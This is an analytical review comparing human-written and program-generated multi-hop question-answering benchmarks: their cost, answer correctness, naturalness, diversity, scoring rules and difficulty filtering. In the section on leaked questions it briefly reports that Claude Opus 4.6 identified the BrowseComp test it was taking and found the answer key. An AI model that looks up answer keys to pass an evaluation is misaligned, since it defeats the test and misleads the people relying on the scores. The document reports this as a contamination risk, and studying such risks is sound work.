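Suppose two workers each list ten dishes and agree on eight. The overlap is 0.8 and the lengths are equal, so the pair passes and the gold answer has the eight shared dishes. If the four dishes that only one worker listed are also correct, the gold answer has only two thirds of the correct dishes. The rule removes wrong answers well but can't restore missing ones, much like a query on an incomplete graph.

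Workers also marked 5,363 intermediate questions as unanswerable from Wikipedia. The team sent 2,398 of these to a second worker because the first had given a poor reason or none. Afterward, 4,083 questions still had no answer, or 4.5% of the data. Finally, the team checked the answer to every complex question by hand.

### What MoNaCo cost

The paper gives no total cost, but its pay rates and counts are enough for a minimum estimate.

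| Task | Number | Pay each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | 1,851 | $0.90 | $1,665.90 |
| Breaking them into steps | 1,851 | $0.50 | $925.50 |
| Intermediate questions with a list as the answer | 8,549 | $0.50 | $4,274.50 |
| Other intermediate questions | 82,224 | $0.20 | $16,444.80 |
| Total | | | $23,310.70 |

The minimum cost is therefore about $23,000, or nearly $18 for each of the 1,315 finished questions, assuming the team had a plan written for every question and paid the lower rate for yes/no answers. Short lookups account for 70% of that cost.

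The second answers to the list questions would add $4,274.50, bringing the total to almost $28,000. That still leaves out repeated short answers, Amazon's fees, trial tasks and the team's own time. MuSiQue gives an idea of how much such extras can add, since its pay rates come to about $7,800 for the finished questions, but Trivedi and colleagues reported spending about $11,000. Even with these extras, a MuSiQue question cost about 44 cents. A MoNaCo question cost some 40 times as much, mostly because people had to look up more facts.

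### BrowseComp: working backwards from the answer

A writer who starts from the answer can avoid most of this work. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions written this way. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes the procedure. The writer picks a person, place or thing, selects properties that together should fit nothing else, and asks what has them all. One question asks the reader to identify a short-lived 1990s television series from clues about three of its actors, one of whom was born in Tennessee. The writers also made sure that another person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes and that the models of the time couldn't answer the question.

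Chenene and colleagues also work outwards from a seed, but their program can check the graph for a second answer that fits the clues. A BrowseComp writer who already knows one series that fits is unlikely to notice another.

Checking these questions afterwards takes a lot of work. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 14 students check 1,005 of the questions against web pages, clue by clue. This took over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes a question, and 830 questions passed. Most of the others failed because the students couldn't find enough evidence, which doesn't prove that the questions were wrong. In a subset of 200 questions that passed, *FineVerify* (2026) identified ten with an inconsistency or more than one valid answer. Two people confirmed each case, but they looked only at questions that a program had flagged, so at least 5% of the subset is flawed.

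### What people can add

A graph stores facts but not the reasons people ask about them. One MoNaCo question is about which traditional Bulgarian dishes would suit a girlfriend who can't eat eggs or dairy. A program with a list of dishes and their ingredients could work out the answer, but if it wrote the question, it would be as likely to exclude parsley and rice. The writer chose eggs and dairy because people are allergic to them.

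People can also use facts that no editor has put into a graph. Wikidata can hold the dates of Andrew Wood's death and *Apple*'s release, but the HotpotQA worker also read that he died days before the album's *planned* release. New facts are another example. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gives each writer a recent event, such as the release of a short documentary in March 2026, and requires at least one clue from the past 90 days. Other people then verify the question. No one could have generated it from a snapshot taken before the event.

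People are good at noticing when words could mean different things. MuSiQue's workers caught chains in which two different things shared a name, and a worker who lists the states of the Deep South has to decide whether Texas and Florida belong, whereas a query applies the graph's definition. But people are poor at noticing when a second entity fits a clear description, which is why the 47 HotpotQA questions needed narrowing. Where a graph covers the clues, a program could run the uniqueness query on a human-written question.

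## Generated and hand-written questions compared

Auditors rarely follow the same instructions for generated questions as for hand-written ones, so the published scores are hard to compare. Few studies put both kinds through the same test. For multi-hop questions, *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison.

### Language models as judges

HopWeaver generates questions from the text of Wikipedia, without using a graph. A language model reads a random article, picks an entity in it, and searches for a second article with more about that entity. It writes one question from each article and merges the two into a bridge question that leaves out the entity's name. For comparison questions, it looks for two similar things that share an attribute, such as the birth dates of two composers. Finally, the model polishes or rejects each question.

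Five language models then judged whether each question in samples of 500 needed more than one document, and scored its quality from 1 to 5.

| Source | Bridge: score | Comparison: score | Bridge: judged multi-hop | Comparison: judged multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopWeaver with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.27 | 4.45 | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| HopWeaver with GLM-4-9B, a small model | 3.87 | 4.26 | 89.8% | 93.9% |
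| HotpotQA | 4.23 | 4.20 | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4.04 | 4.42 | 92.8% | 97.6% |
| MuSiQue | 3.78 | none | 91.2% | none |

On bridge questions, HopWeaver's best version scored practically the same as HotpotQA. HopWeaver counts 2WikiMultiHopQA as a human dataset, but a program generated it by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, so it is the only graph-based set in the table. It scored lower than HotpotQA on bridge questions and higher on comparison questions.

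The judges probably accepted too many questions as needing several documents. They accepted 92.8% of HotpotQA's bridge questions, but when Min and colleagues sorted 100 of these by hand, about a third needed only one paragraph, whatever other paragraphs came with the question. One of HopWeaver's worked examples has the same fault. It asks which medical condition is caused by compression from the structure that forms where the crura of the diaphragm meet. The solver is meant to find the structure, the median arcuate ligament, in one article and the syndrome named after it in another. But Wikipedia's article on the syndrome also explains where the ligament forms, so the solver needs only that article.

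Shen and colleagues compared the judges with people by asking three master's students to pick the better question in each of 50 pairs. The students' majority choice matched the models' choice 94% of the time. But the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.3, so the result is weak evidence about a gap as small as 4.27 to 4.23. The judges may also rate HopWeaver's wording higher partly because another language model wrote it.

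### Correctness: an audit of 16 older datasets

Zhang and colleagues carried out the widest check of answers before building KGQAGen. They sampled more than 1,000 questions from 16 older question datasets made for knowledge graphs. Two annotators checked whether each question was clear, its stored answer was right, and any accompanying query was faithful. They report that 57% of questions were correct on average across the datasets, including 52% of the WebQSP sample and 49% of the ComplexWebQuestions sample. This is worrying because about 30 papers from 2022 to 2025 tested their systems on one or both of these two datasets.

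The audit doesn't separate hand-written from generated questions, but the dataset descriptions are detailed enough to sort the datasets by how their questions were produced. The audit reports one result for LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 together.

| How the questions began | Share judged correct | Average |
|---|---|---|
| People asked or wrote them | WebQSP 52%, QALD-9 62%, ComplexQuestions 63%, QALD-9-Plus 63%, FreebaseQA 99% | 68% |
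| A program drew them from a graph | MetaQA 20%, GrailQA 30%, LC-QuAD 38%, Dynamic-KGQA 45%, ComplexWebQuestions 49%, KQA Pro 67%, GraphQuestions 70%, CFQ 72% | 49% |
| Mixed origins | SimpleDBpediaQA 43%, CSQA 65% | 54% |

Questions originally written by people did better on average than generated ones, but the two groups overlap a lot. Much of the lead comes from FreebaseQA, a collection of trivia questions so simple that GPT-4o answered 90% of them without the knowledge graph. Excluding FreebaseQA, the human-written group averages 60%.

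These numbers are rough. Most samples had 60 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, too wide to distinguish KQA Pro from QALD-9. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. FreebaseQA's score of 98.67% is impossible with 60 questions, since 59 correct answers would be 98.33%. The published scores average 56%, or 55% with LC-QuAD counted twice, so the 57% must come from some other calculation.

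Age is a bigger problem. WebQSP includes a question about who is president of Peru "now" and gives the answer as Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. MetaQA, from 2018, has a question about the release dates of films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby*, and the auditors faulted its answer partly because it omitted a film from 2023. No dataset can meet that standard for long, and MoNaCo estimates that only half of its own answers will stay the same indefinitely. If WebQSP had a similar mix, it could have been fully correct in 2016 and still have scored not much above 50% in the audit.

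KQA Pro's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. Experts who searched its graph by hand agreed with 97.5% of the stored answers, while the auditors accepted 67%. Part of the gap must come from the dataset's age, and part from errors in the graph, which the experts' test couldn't detect. The auditors' strictness also explains some of it. One question asks who has the notable work *The Scorpion King*, produced by Vince McMahon, and the stored answer is Dwayne Johnson. The auditors called this incomplete because anyone involved in the production could count.

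Zhang and colleagues were also arguing for a replacement dataset. They used the same protocol on their own dataset and judged 96% of it correct, but they had just built it from a current copy of Wikidata, so its answers had not had time to go out of date. The audit is a good reason to recheck old datasets before using them, but it is weak evidence on whether people or programs produce better answers. Nobody seems to have tested that by comparing new questions of both kinds.

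### Naturalness: who would ask this?

Wolfson and colleagues tested whether MoNaCo's questions look like ones people really ask. They recruited 18 graduate students, none of them co-authors, and showed them 100 questions from each of nine datasets without naming the source. For each question, the students chose the most likely writer (an expert, an ordinary user or a rule-based script) and rated from 1 to 5 how likely the writer was to know the answer already.

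The second rating is more interesting because people seeking information usually don't know the answer yet. One of the team's examples of a contrived question is "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?" Someone who wonders about the producer's sibling would probably already know the producer's name.

The students attributed 7% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, to a script and 13% to an expert. For MoNaCo, the figures were 20% and 49%. HotpotQA and MuSiQue did much worse on both ratings, as did QAMPARI and QUEST, two datasets that programs helped to build. Yet people wrote every HotpotQA question and worded every MuSiQue question. They started from given facts, whereas MoNaCo's writers started from something a person might want to know. The starting point seems to matter more for naturalness than whether a person or a program writes the question.

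Each of the study's 18 students rated 50 questions, and no question was rated twice, so the study can't show how often two students would agree. A share based on 100 questions also has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. People wrote all of MoNaCo's questions, so the students were wrong about the 20% they attributed to a script. None of the nine datasets had questions written by a language model, so the study can't show how the newer generators would do.

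Ji and colleagues had three annotators rate the grammar, clarity and natural phrasing of questions that a language model had worded. The annotators rated 90 questions from each half of DeepAmbigQA, and the averages were 2.86 out of 3 for questions without an ambiguous name and 2.91 for those with one. These scores measure fluency, so the question about the producer's sibling, which is grammatical and easy to understand, would probably score close to 3 as well. The annotators rated no hand-written questions for comparison.

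Questions worded by people are not always fluent. Workers were supposed to put the questions in LC-QuAD 2.0 into normal English, but Moya Loustaunau and Hogan, in *QAWiki*, found many like "Where is {disciples} of {Nadia Boulanger}, which has {location of death} is {Azores} ?"

### Variety of reasoning and variety of subject

Two studies compared datasets for variety and came to opposite conclusions about generated questions, because they measured different things.

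Wolfson and colleagues counted reasoning patterns. They took 200 questions from each dataset, broke each question into steps, and recorded only the sequence of operations, such as three lookups, then a grouping, then a sort. They summarised the result with Shannon's diversity index,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where *pᵢ* is the share of questions that follow pattern *i*. The index is zero if every question has the same pattern and rises as the questions spread over more patterns. A convenient way to read it is e^H, the number of equally common patterns that would give the same index.

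| Dataset | Patterns in 200 questions | H | e^H |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoNaCo | 119 | 4.48 | 88 |
| HotpotQA | 36 | 2.39 | 11 |
| MuSiQue | 30 | 1.93 | 7 |
| Natural Questions | 13 | 0.56 | 2 |

MoNaCo has far more patterns than the other datasets, but the method of comparison may have favored it. Its questions have about five steps each, compared with about two for HotpotQA, and longer questions allow more patterns. Four people wrote MoNaCo's steps, while GPT-4o wrote those of the other datasets. The same question can often be broken down in several valid ways, so four people are likely to produce more patterns than one model.

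Lee and colleagues measured how much the questions in DRBENCHER vary in meaning. They used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculated the dissimilarity of two questions with embeddings *u* and *v* as 1 − cos(u, v) and averaged it over all pairs. With one embedding model, DRBENCHER scored 0.548, BrowseComp-Plus 0.498, and two hand-made sets of mathematics and science problems 0.448 and 0.446. DRBENCHER also scored highest with two other embedding models.

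DRBENCHER's questions are further apart than those in a set made up entirely of mathematics, mostly because they cover history, finance, biochemistry, computer security and geography. The team had also removed near-duplicates from DRBENCHER beforehand. Its wording, however, was the most repetitive of the four sets compared.

Two questions can have embeddings that are far apart but share the same reasoning pattern, such as one asking who founded the company that distributed *La La Land* and another asking who founded the company that makes a certain drug. A program can produce thousands of questions like these by changing the names, and they will score as diverse on the embedding measure. All of DRBENCHER's questions follow the same outline of identifying something, looking up its numbers, and calculating.

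*The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) compares datasets of Wikidata questions by stripping the names, properties and values from their SPARQL queries and counting the distinct patterns left. LC-QuAD 2.0, which a program generated from templates, has only 45 patterns in 30,152 queries, while QAWiki, which people wrote by hand, has 334 in 518. Generators that let a language model write the query should produce much more varied patterns than LC-QuAD's templates, but the count doesn't include any of them.

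### Cost, with the checking included

Shen and colleagues estimate that generating 1,000 questions with HopWeaver and Gemini 2.5 Flash costs $7.90, including failed attempts, or about 0.8 cents per question. Having GPT-4o alone score those questions would cost $27.72, more than three times as much. By comparison, a MuSiQue question cost about 44 cents and a MoNaCo question nearly $18.

But the money spent on hand-written questions also paid for people to read the evidence. To compare like with like, a generated question needs a human check too, and the questions that fail have to be paid for as well. If generating a question costs *g*, checking it costs *c*, and a share *v* of the questions pass, then

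cost per usable question = (g + c) / v.

The times below come from two earlier projects, SPARTA and BrowseComp-Plus. The calculation assumes pay of $15 an hour and DRBENCHER's pass rate of 76%.

| Check | Time per question | Cost per usable question |
|---|---|---|
| A person who can read the query compares it with the wording | 27 seconds | about 16 cents |
| A person verifies every clue on the web | 24 minutes | about $8 |

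A generated question that gets the quick check costs roughly a third as much as a MuSiQue question. One that gets the thorough check costs about 18 times as much, though MuSiQue's workers never checked whether a question had only one answer. Checking accounts for almost all of the cost in both cases. A typical two-step question has far fewer clues to check than a BrowseComp question, so checking it should take much less than 24 minutes.

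Generating questions by program saves the most money when each question needs many facts. MuSiQue and MoNaCo both cost around 20 cents per fact, so the price of a hand-written question rises with the number of lookups. DeepAmbigQA's questions without an ambiguous name involve 463 entities on average. Paying people 20 cents to look up each one would cost more than $90 a question, while a program does it almost for free. However, this is only a saving if the graph's lists are complete, because checking them for missing names would take most of the same lookups.

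### Relations that a graph doesn't store

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *BMGQ* to building questions from graphs at all. They argue that pipelines like the one behind 2WikiMultiHopQA are limited to explicit relation paths, which lack the ambiguity that makes a question hard to search for. Shen and colleagues similarly criticize graphs for their gaps in coverage and fixed schemas.

BMGQ takes its relations from text instead. It collects an article's links to other articles and keeps only those that name a specific person, place, organisation or event. A language model then checks whether a sentence that mentions both entities supports one of six general relations, such as "causes", "is part of" or "has attribute".

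For example, Wikipedia's article on Japan Airlines mentions that in 2005 the company began flying a Boeing 777 with a picture of the actor Shingo Katori on its side. Wikidata has no obvious property for this, so a program that follows the graph's links would probably never connect Katori to the airline. BMGQ connects them, but it records only that Katori is an "attribute" of Japan Airlines, so a language model has to infer the actual relation from the Wikipedia sentence when writing the question.

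Qiu and colleagues cite relation-type diversity as evidence that their questions are richer. BMGQ scores 2.95, BrowseComp 2.47 and HotpotQA 0.76. They describe the measure as the average number of different relation types per question, but that average can't be below 1 if every question contains a relation. Their formula adds up all the relations and divides by six. HotpotQA has 4.56 links per question, and 4.56 / 6 = 0.76. The measure therefore shows only that BMGQ's questions have more links, not that the links are more varied.

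A program built the Monaco question entirely from Wikidata facts, yet the question has 16 links, vague descriptions and no obvious search term. Lack of ambiguity is a fair criticism of 2WikiMultiHopQA's short templates, but it doesn't apply to questions generated from graphs in general.

Taking relations from text also rules out using a query to check that the answer is unique. BMGQ accepts a question if most of the models that try it give the stored answer. Otherwise, it checks the clues against the other answers the models proposed, so it misses any other valid answer that no model proposed. Human annotators passed 87% of a sample, and the failures included questions whose clues were too vague to identify a single answer.

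Qiu and colleagues also rely on structured facts. For Japan Airlines, their system adds the founding year, main airport and airline alliance, which are enough to identify the company. This makes the answer more certain, but a solver can then ignore the clue about the actor, so the question would fail the necessity test that graph-based generators use.

Finally, much of what people want to know is already structured. In MoNaCo, whose question writers could ask about anything, 68% of the evidence came from tables and 30% from sentences. A graph could hold most of the facts in such tables, although Wikidata often lacks them. The objection is strongest for questions about reasons, intentions and one-off events, like the picture on the plane.

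### Starting from what people ask

Another approach keeps the graph but lets people decide what to ask. Walter and Bast started from real queries to Wikidata's public query service, logged in 2017 and 2018. They used those that an earlier project had classified as coming from people rather than automated programs. After removing duplicates, they had about 860,000 queries.

The publishers of the logs had anonymised them by deleting comments and replacing longer pieces of text with placeholders, so many of the queries no longer returned anything. A language model repaired each query, ran it on a current copy of Wikidata, and wrote one to three questions for it. This took about 30 seconds per query. So far the team has processed about 450,000 queries and kept 335,450 question-query pairs. If the hardware cost $3 an hour, each pair would cost about 3 cents.

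The repairs sometimes changed what the user had asked. About half of the final queries use exactly the same Wikidata identifiers as the originals, but 2.8%, or more than 9,000, share none. The last filter removes queries that fail to run or return nothing, but it doesn't check whether the question matches the query.

People who write SPARQL also have unusual needs. The largest group of near-duplicates in the dataset has 165 questions about which film has a certain identifier in an online film database. These were real requests, but probably made to tidy up data. Moya Loustaunau and Hogan make a similar criticism of SPINACH, an earlier dataset built from queries that users had discussed on a Wikidata forum. One of its questions asks which properties appear in claims about public elections and how often. They describe such questions as closer to an explanation of a query than to something a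 person would naturally ask.

For QAWiki, two computer scientists wrote the questions first and the queries afterwards. The dataset has 526 questions in English and Spanish, and the two wrote almost all of them, working on and off for more than two years. A typical question is "How old was Daniel Day-Lewis when he won his first Academy Award?" Writing the questions first kept the dataset small, and the questions reflect what the two thought people would ask.

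QAWiki also keeps imperfect questions, which most generators discard. "What is the largest country in Africa?" could refer to area or population, so QAWiki labels it ambiguous and links it to a version that specifies area. Another label marks queries whose answers are probably incomplete because Wikidata is missing facts. Researchers can then test whether a model notices these problems.

Many of the queries are general enough for a program to reuse. The one for "Which university in Pakistan has the most students?" still works with a city or continent in place of "Pakistan". A single hand-written question could provide hundreds of others that a person might ask. Some would be pointless, such as the one for Monaco, which has only one university, but a necessity test on "the most students" would catch these.

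## What model scores on generated questions measure

Researchers build most of these question sets to compare models. A model's score depends on the model, but also on how strictly the researchers mark its answers, what it can look up, and which questions they discarded beforehand.

### Marking a list of answers

Suppose the question is "Which films did Christopher Nolan direct and Hans Zimmer score?" The gold answer, G, has six films: *Batman Begins*, *The Dark Knight*, *The Dark Knight Rises*, *Inception*, *Interstellar* and *Dunkirk*. If A is the model's list, then

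precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|,

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|,

and exact match is 1 if A = G and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the model gave. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six films | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
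| *Inception*, *Interstellar*, *Dunkirk* | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All six films and *Oppenheimer* | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0 |
| The *Dark Knight* trilogy, *Inception*, *Interstellar*, *Dunkirk* | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |

The last answer is completely correct, but a program that compares names can't find "the *Dark Knight* trilogy" in the gold list and counts three films as missing.

Some researchers avoid this problem with a looser rule. For *MINTQA*, a set of multi-hop questions generated from Wikidata, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) count a reply as right if the gold answer appears anywhere in it. If the gold answer were *Dunkirk*, a reply that listed every Nolan film would pass.

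Others use an LLM judge. To mark answers to their KGQAGen questions, Zhang and colleagues first use a program that puts both answer lists in lower case and alphabetical order and compares them. If the lists differ, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they mean the same thing. When GPT-4o answered from memory, adding the judge raised its measured accuracy from 45% to 54%.

Because this judge receives only answers that failed the first stage, it can raise a score but not lower it. It may also be too lenient. GPT-4o answered the questions a second time with the relevant Wikidata facts provided, so it could copy names exactly and should have needed much less help with wording. But the judge accepted about 14% of the answers that had failed the first stage, almost the same as the 16% it accepted when GPT-4o answered from memory. Either many of the remaining failures were formatting problems, or the judge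 accepted some wrong answers.

### Answers the models never found

Ji and colleagues tested ten models on DeepAmbigQA in November 2025. The models could search a copy of Wikipedia several times per question, using a tool that returns the passages closest in meaning to the query. Here are three of the ten.

| Model | Precision: plain | Precision: ambiguous | Recall: plain | Recall: ambiguous | Exact match: plain | Exact match: ambiguous |
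|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Most of the names the models gave were right, but their lists were too short. Exact match gives no credit for an incomplete list, which lowers scores heavily when lists are long. The plain questions have 8.8 answers on average, and a model that found each name with an independent probability of 95% would complete a list of that length only about 64% of the time. At GPT-5's recall of 71%, the same calculation gives 5%. Its actual score of 21% means that its omissions were concentrated in some questions, probably those with the longest lists.

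On ambiguous questions, a model can lose recall by answering only the most likely reading. For the question about films directed by cast members of *City of God*, the gold answer has two films for the Brazilian film of that name and four for the Indian one. A model that gives only the two films for the Brazilian one has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third. Most people who ask the question probably mean the Brazilian film, so the score partly measures whether a model answers for every possible reading.

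In 71% of GPT-5's failures, correct answers were missing from the passages that the search tool returned. In 12%, they were in the passages but GPT-5 left them out. A failure can count in both groups. The score therefore partly measures the search tool, although the model also chooses what to search for. When Ji and colleagues told the models to expand the query and sort out ambiguous names before answering, GPT-5's recall on ambiguous questions rose by 0.13 with the same tool. Some of the missing answers may not be in Wikipedia, and a wrong name in the gold answer lowers every model's recall.

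OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5, so these scores describe the models of 2025.

### What the models could look up

Scores from different datasets can't be ranked against each other, because the models had different kinds of help.

| Dataset | Published | Best result | What the model could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoNaCo (hand-written) | August 2025 | o3: F1 of 61%, 38.7% fully correct | its memory |
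| KGQAGen | 2025 | GPT-4o with the PoG method: 60% | a program that explores Wikidata |
| DeepAmbigQA, plain questions | November 2025 | GPT-5: 21% exact match | search in a copy of Wikipedia |
| DRBENCHER | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 20% | its memory |
| Wikidata Search Traces | October 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B: 74% | functions for exploring Wikidata, called from code |

In a separate test on KGQAGen's questions, Zhang and colleagues gave models the few facts used to build each question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54% to 85%. LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, rose from 12% to 74%, well above the 57% that GPT-4.1 scored from memory. Most of the difficulty of these questions therefore lies in finding the facts.

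The test with the facts supplied measures reasoning poorly, because the facts often reveal the answer. For the question about the Nobel Peace Prize nominee who founded the International Volapük Academy, the supporting facts are two triples that name only one person, Johann Martin Schleyer, so a model can answer by picking out the person.

On MoNaCo, supplying the evidence helped much less. Wolfson and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all the pages and tables that the annotators had used, and F1 rose by about 10 points, to at most 59%. The average question needs 43 pages, so the model still has to extract dozens of facts and combine them correctly. Twenty passages from an ordinary keyword search can't cover many of these questions, and supplying them lowered scores by more than 12 points compared with supplying none, even though the instructions told the models to ignore irrelevant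 text.

DRBENCHER is meant for agents that browse the web and run code, but Lee and colleagues list no tools in the settings for their main test and describe the models as recalling figures from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the hidden entity 86% of the time and gave the right number 20% of the time. In 64% of its failures, it found the entity but used a wrong value for one of the entity's properties, such as a figure from a company filing. A numerical answer must be within 2% of the stored one, so an approximate memory is usually not enough. The 20% score therefore mainly measures how precisely the model remembers numbers, and an agent with a browser could do much better or worse.

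### Letting models query the graph

A solver could also skip Wikipedia and search the graph that the answers came from. When Ji and colleagues gave models a tool that runs SPARQL queries, GPT-5's exact match on plain questions fell from 0.21 to 0.03, and its precision fell from 0.93 to 0.30. The models wrote queries with syntax errors or the wrong identifiers. To ask for a film's cast, for example, a model has to know that "cast member" is P161. Precision fell so far that many runs probably ended without a usable answer.

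In October 2026, Chenene and colleagues had more success with an interface that doesn't require SPARQL. Their models use 13 functions for tasks such as finding an item by name or listing its links. The program rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in the question or an earlier result, so models can't use made-up identifiers.

The team compared two ways of using these functions. In ordinary tool calling, each result goes straight into the model's conversation. In the code interface, the model writes Python that can call the functions in a loop, keep the results in variables, and print only the parts it needs. The code can also pass selected text to a second model call to interpret. The team tested two models with both interfaces on 100 questions, half of which named the entity and asked for one fact about it.

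| Model | Interface | One-fact questions (of 50) | Multi-hop questions (of 50) | Total | Function calls per multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | code | 46 | 28 | 74 | 620 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | tool calling | 40 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| gpt-6-luna | code | 42 | 19 | 61 | 15,575 |
| gpt-6-luna | tool calling | 40 | 9 | 49 | 13 |

The number of calls is so large because programs make them in loops. One clue in the Monaco question, "sport: auto racing", fits 16,593 entities. A program can check them one by one, which would be impossible for a model that had to read every result. For gpt-6-luna, the code interface used about 75,000 tokens per multi-hop question, only slightly more than the 66,000 used with tool calling.

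Models scored higher with code than with tool calling because they searched further. gpt-6-luna reached the target entity in 35 of the 50 multi-hop runs with code and 17 with tool calling, while Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 39 with code and 27 with tool calling. Once a model had reached the target, it answered correctly about as often with either interface. So a model's score on the same questions and data can be quite different depending on how it handles its search results.

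With only 100 questions, a gap of 12 or 14 points could be partly luck, though both models improved. Chenene and colleagues didn't give the two interfaces equal numbers of function calls, so they can't tell how much of the gain comes from searching more. They also ran every model at low reasoning effort, so the results aren't an upper limit on what current models can do.

The two findings about graph access are compatible because Ji and colleagues tested whether 2025 models could write correct SPARQL, while Chenene and colleagues tested whether newer models could explore a graph through simple functions. Chenene and colleagues also drew their questions from the same frozen graph that the solvers searched, so it contained every fact needed for an answer.

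### Measuring difficulty from the question

Because scores depend so much on the setting, it would help to have a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model. The number of hops is the obvious candidate. He et al. had GPT-4o write questions with one to four hops from chains of Wikidata facts. In the larger of their two sets, GPT-4o answered 78% of the one-hop questions from memory. The paper reports 20% for three hops and 16% for four, but it is unclear which model these figures describe. When models received the correct sub-questions and the right passages for each one, they answered over 90% of the questions. The models therefore found the individual steps easy but had trouble working out the steps and finding the facts.

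Lee and colleagues use a *Compositional Complexity Index*,

CCI = E + P,

where E is the number of entities a solver has to identify and P is the number of properties to look up. A question that requires identifying the Zugspitze, a German mountain, and finding its height has a CCI of 2. A question about the population density of Los Ángeles in Chile has a CCI of 3, because the solver needs both the population and the area. The average accuracy of the six models falls as the index rises, but it also varies greatly by subject:

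| CCI | All questions | History | Biochemistry | Geography | Finance | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8% | 37.5% | 34.7% | 13.9% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 15.6% | 6.9% | 31.5% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| 4 or more | 7.4% | 20.5% | 6.8% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

Models correctly answered the most complex history questions more than three times as often as the simplest finance questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that financial filings and security databases are rare in the text models learn from. Some cells are unreliable, and the 31.5% for geography comes from only three questions. But the overall link between the complexity index and accuracy is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22. The index doesn't measure how obscure the clues are, so identifying a mountain counts as 1 whether the clue is its country or a minor geological feature.

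Chenene and colleagues measure obscurity by how prominent an *entity* is in Wikidata, while He and colleagues count how often a *fact* appears in the text of Wikipedia. The two measures can disagree because a famous person can have obscure facts. Obscurity doesn't always make a question harder. When He and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B the correct passages, it did best on questions whose facts were all common or all rare, and worse on mixtures. They think the model had trouble deciding when to rely on its memory and when to use the passages.

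The second set tests recent knowledge, and GPT-4o answered only 21% of its one-hop questions from memory. A fact counts as "new" if it is in Wikidata's June 2024 copy but not its June 2021 copy. This shows when the fact was added to Wikidata, which is only a rough guide to when something happened. For example, if an editor added a 19th-century painter's birthplace in 2022, it would count as new even though models might have known it for years.

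### Difficulty relative to a model

Many researchers instead define a question as difficult if a model fails it, and keep only those questions. For DRBENCHER, gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions, then tried each one ten times from memory and ten times with a browser, Python and other tools. The program discarded a question if at least half of the attempts in either round were right.

A low score for gpt-oss-120b on the remaining questions would therefore show very little, because the filter had already removed the ones it could usually answer. Other models are affected less predictably. Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with Llama 4 Maverick on the same candidates:

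| Questions kept by | Number |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b's filter | 113 |
| Llama 4 Maverick's filter | 193 |
| both | 89 |

Llama, the weaker model here, failed more questions, so its filter kept more. But it could usually solve 24 questions that gpt-oss-120b could not, so the order of difficulty differs between the two models. Lee and colleagues treat the choice of filter model as a way to control how hard the dataset is. That choice also affects which questions the dataset contains, since more than half of those that Llama's filter kept were too easy for gpt-oss-120b.

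Some of the disagreement is due to chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 386/1024, or about 38%, chance of succeeding at most four times out of ten. Such a question would sometimes pass the filter and sometimes fail, even with the same model.

Filtering may also lower the scores of models related to the filter model. GPT-5.2 answered 10.6% of the validated DRBENCHER questions correctly and Llama 4 Maverick answered 17.9%, although Llama is older and generally weaker. Both GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b come from OpenAI, and models with similar training may fail on similar questions. The gap may have other causes, such as the 8,192-token limit on each reply, which could have cut off a model that reasons at length.

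A filter that keeps only questions models get wrong also tends to keep questions with wrong gold answers. Hand-written sets have the same weakness if their writers filtered questions this way, as BrowseComp's did.

### Leaked questions and remembered facts

Once a fixed set of questions is public, its answers can end up in the training data of later models or on pages that a search agent can find. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp and found the answer key. Generating new questions removes that risk because their answers haven't been published.

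Newly generated questions may still ask about old facts, such as the number of laps in the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix (78). A model that has never seen such a question may still remember the fact it asks about.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, measured how much a model's memory of facts can matter. They gave three models the same questions about films and sports, which date from March 2024, without letting them search.

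| Model | Training data ends | Films | Sports | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 44% | 33% | 27% |

When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021), and the newest, Qwen3-32B, answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). Qwen3-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the others, so size can't explain its lead.

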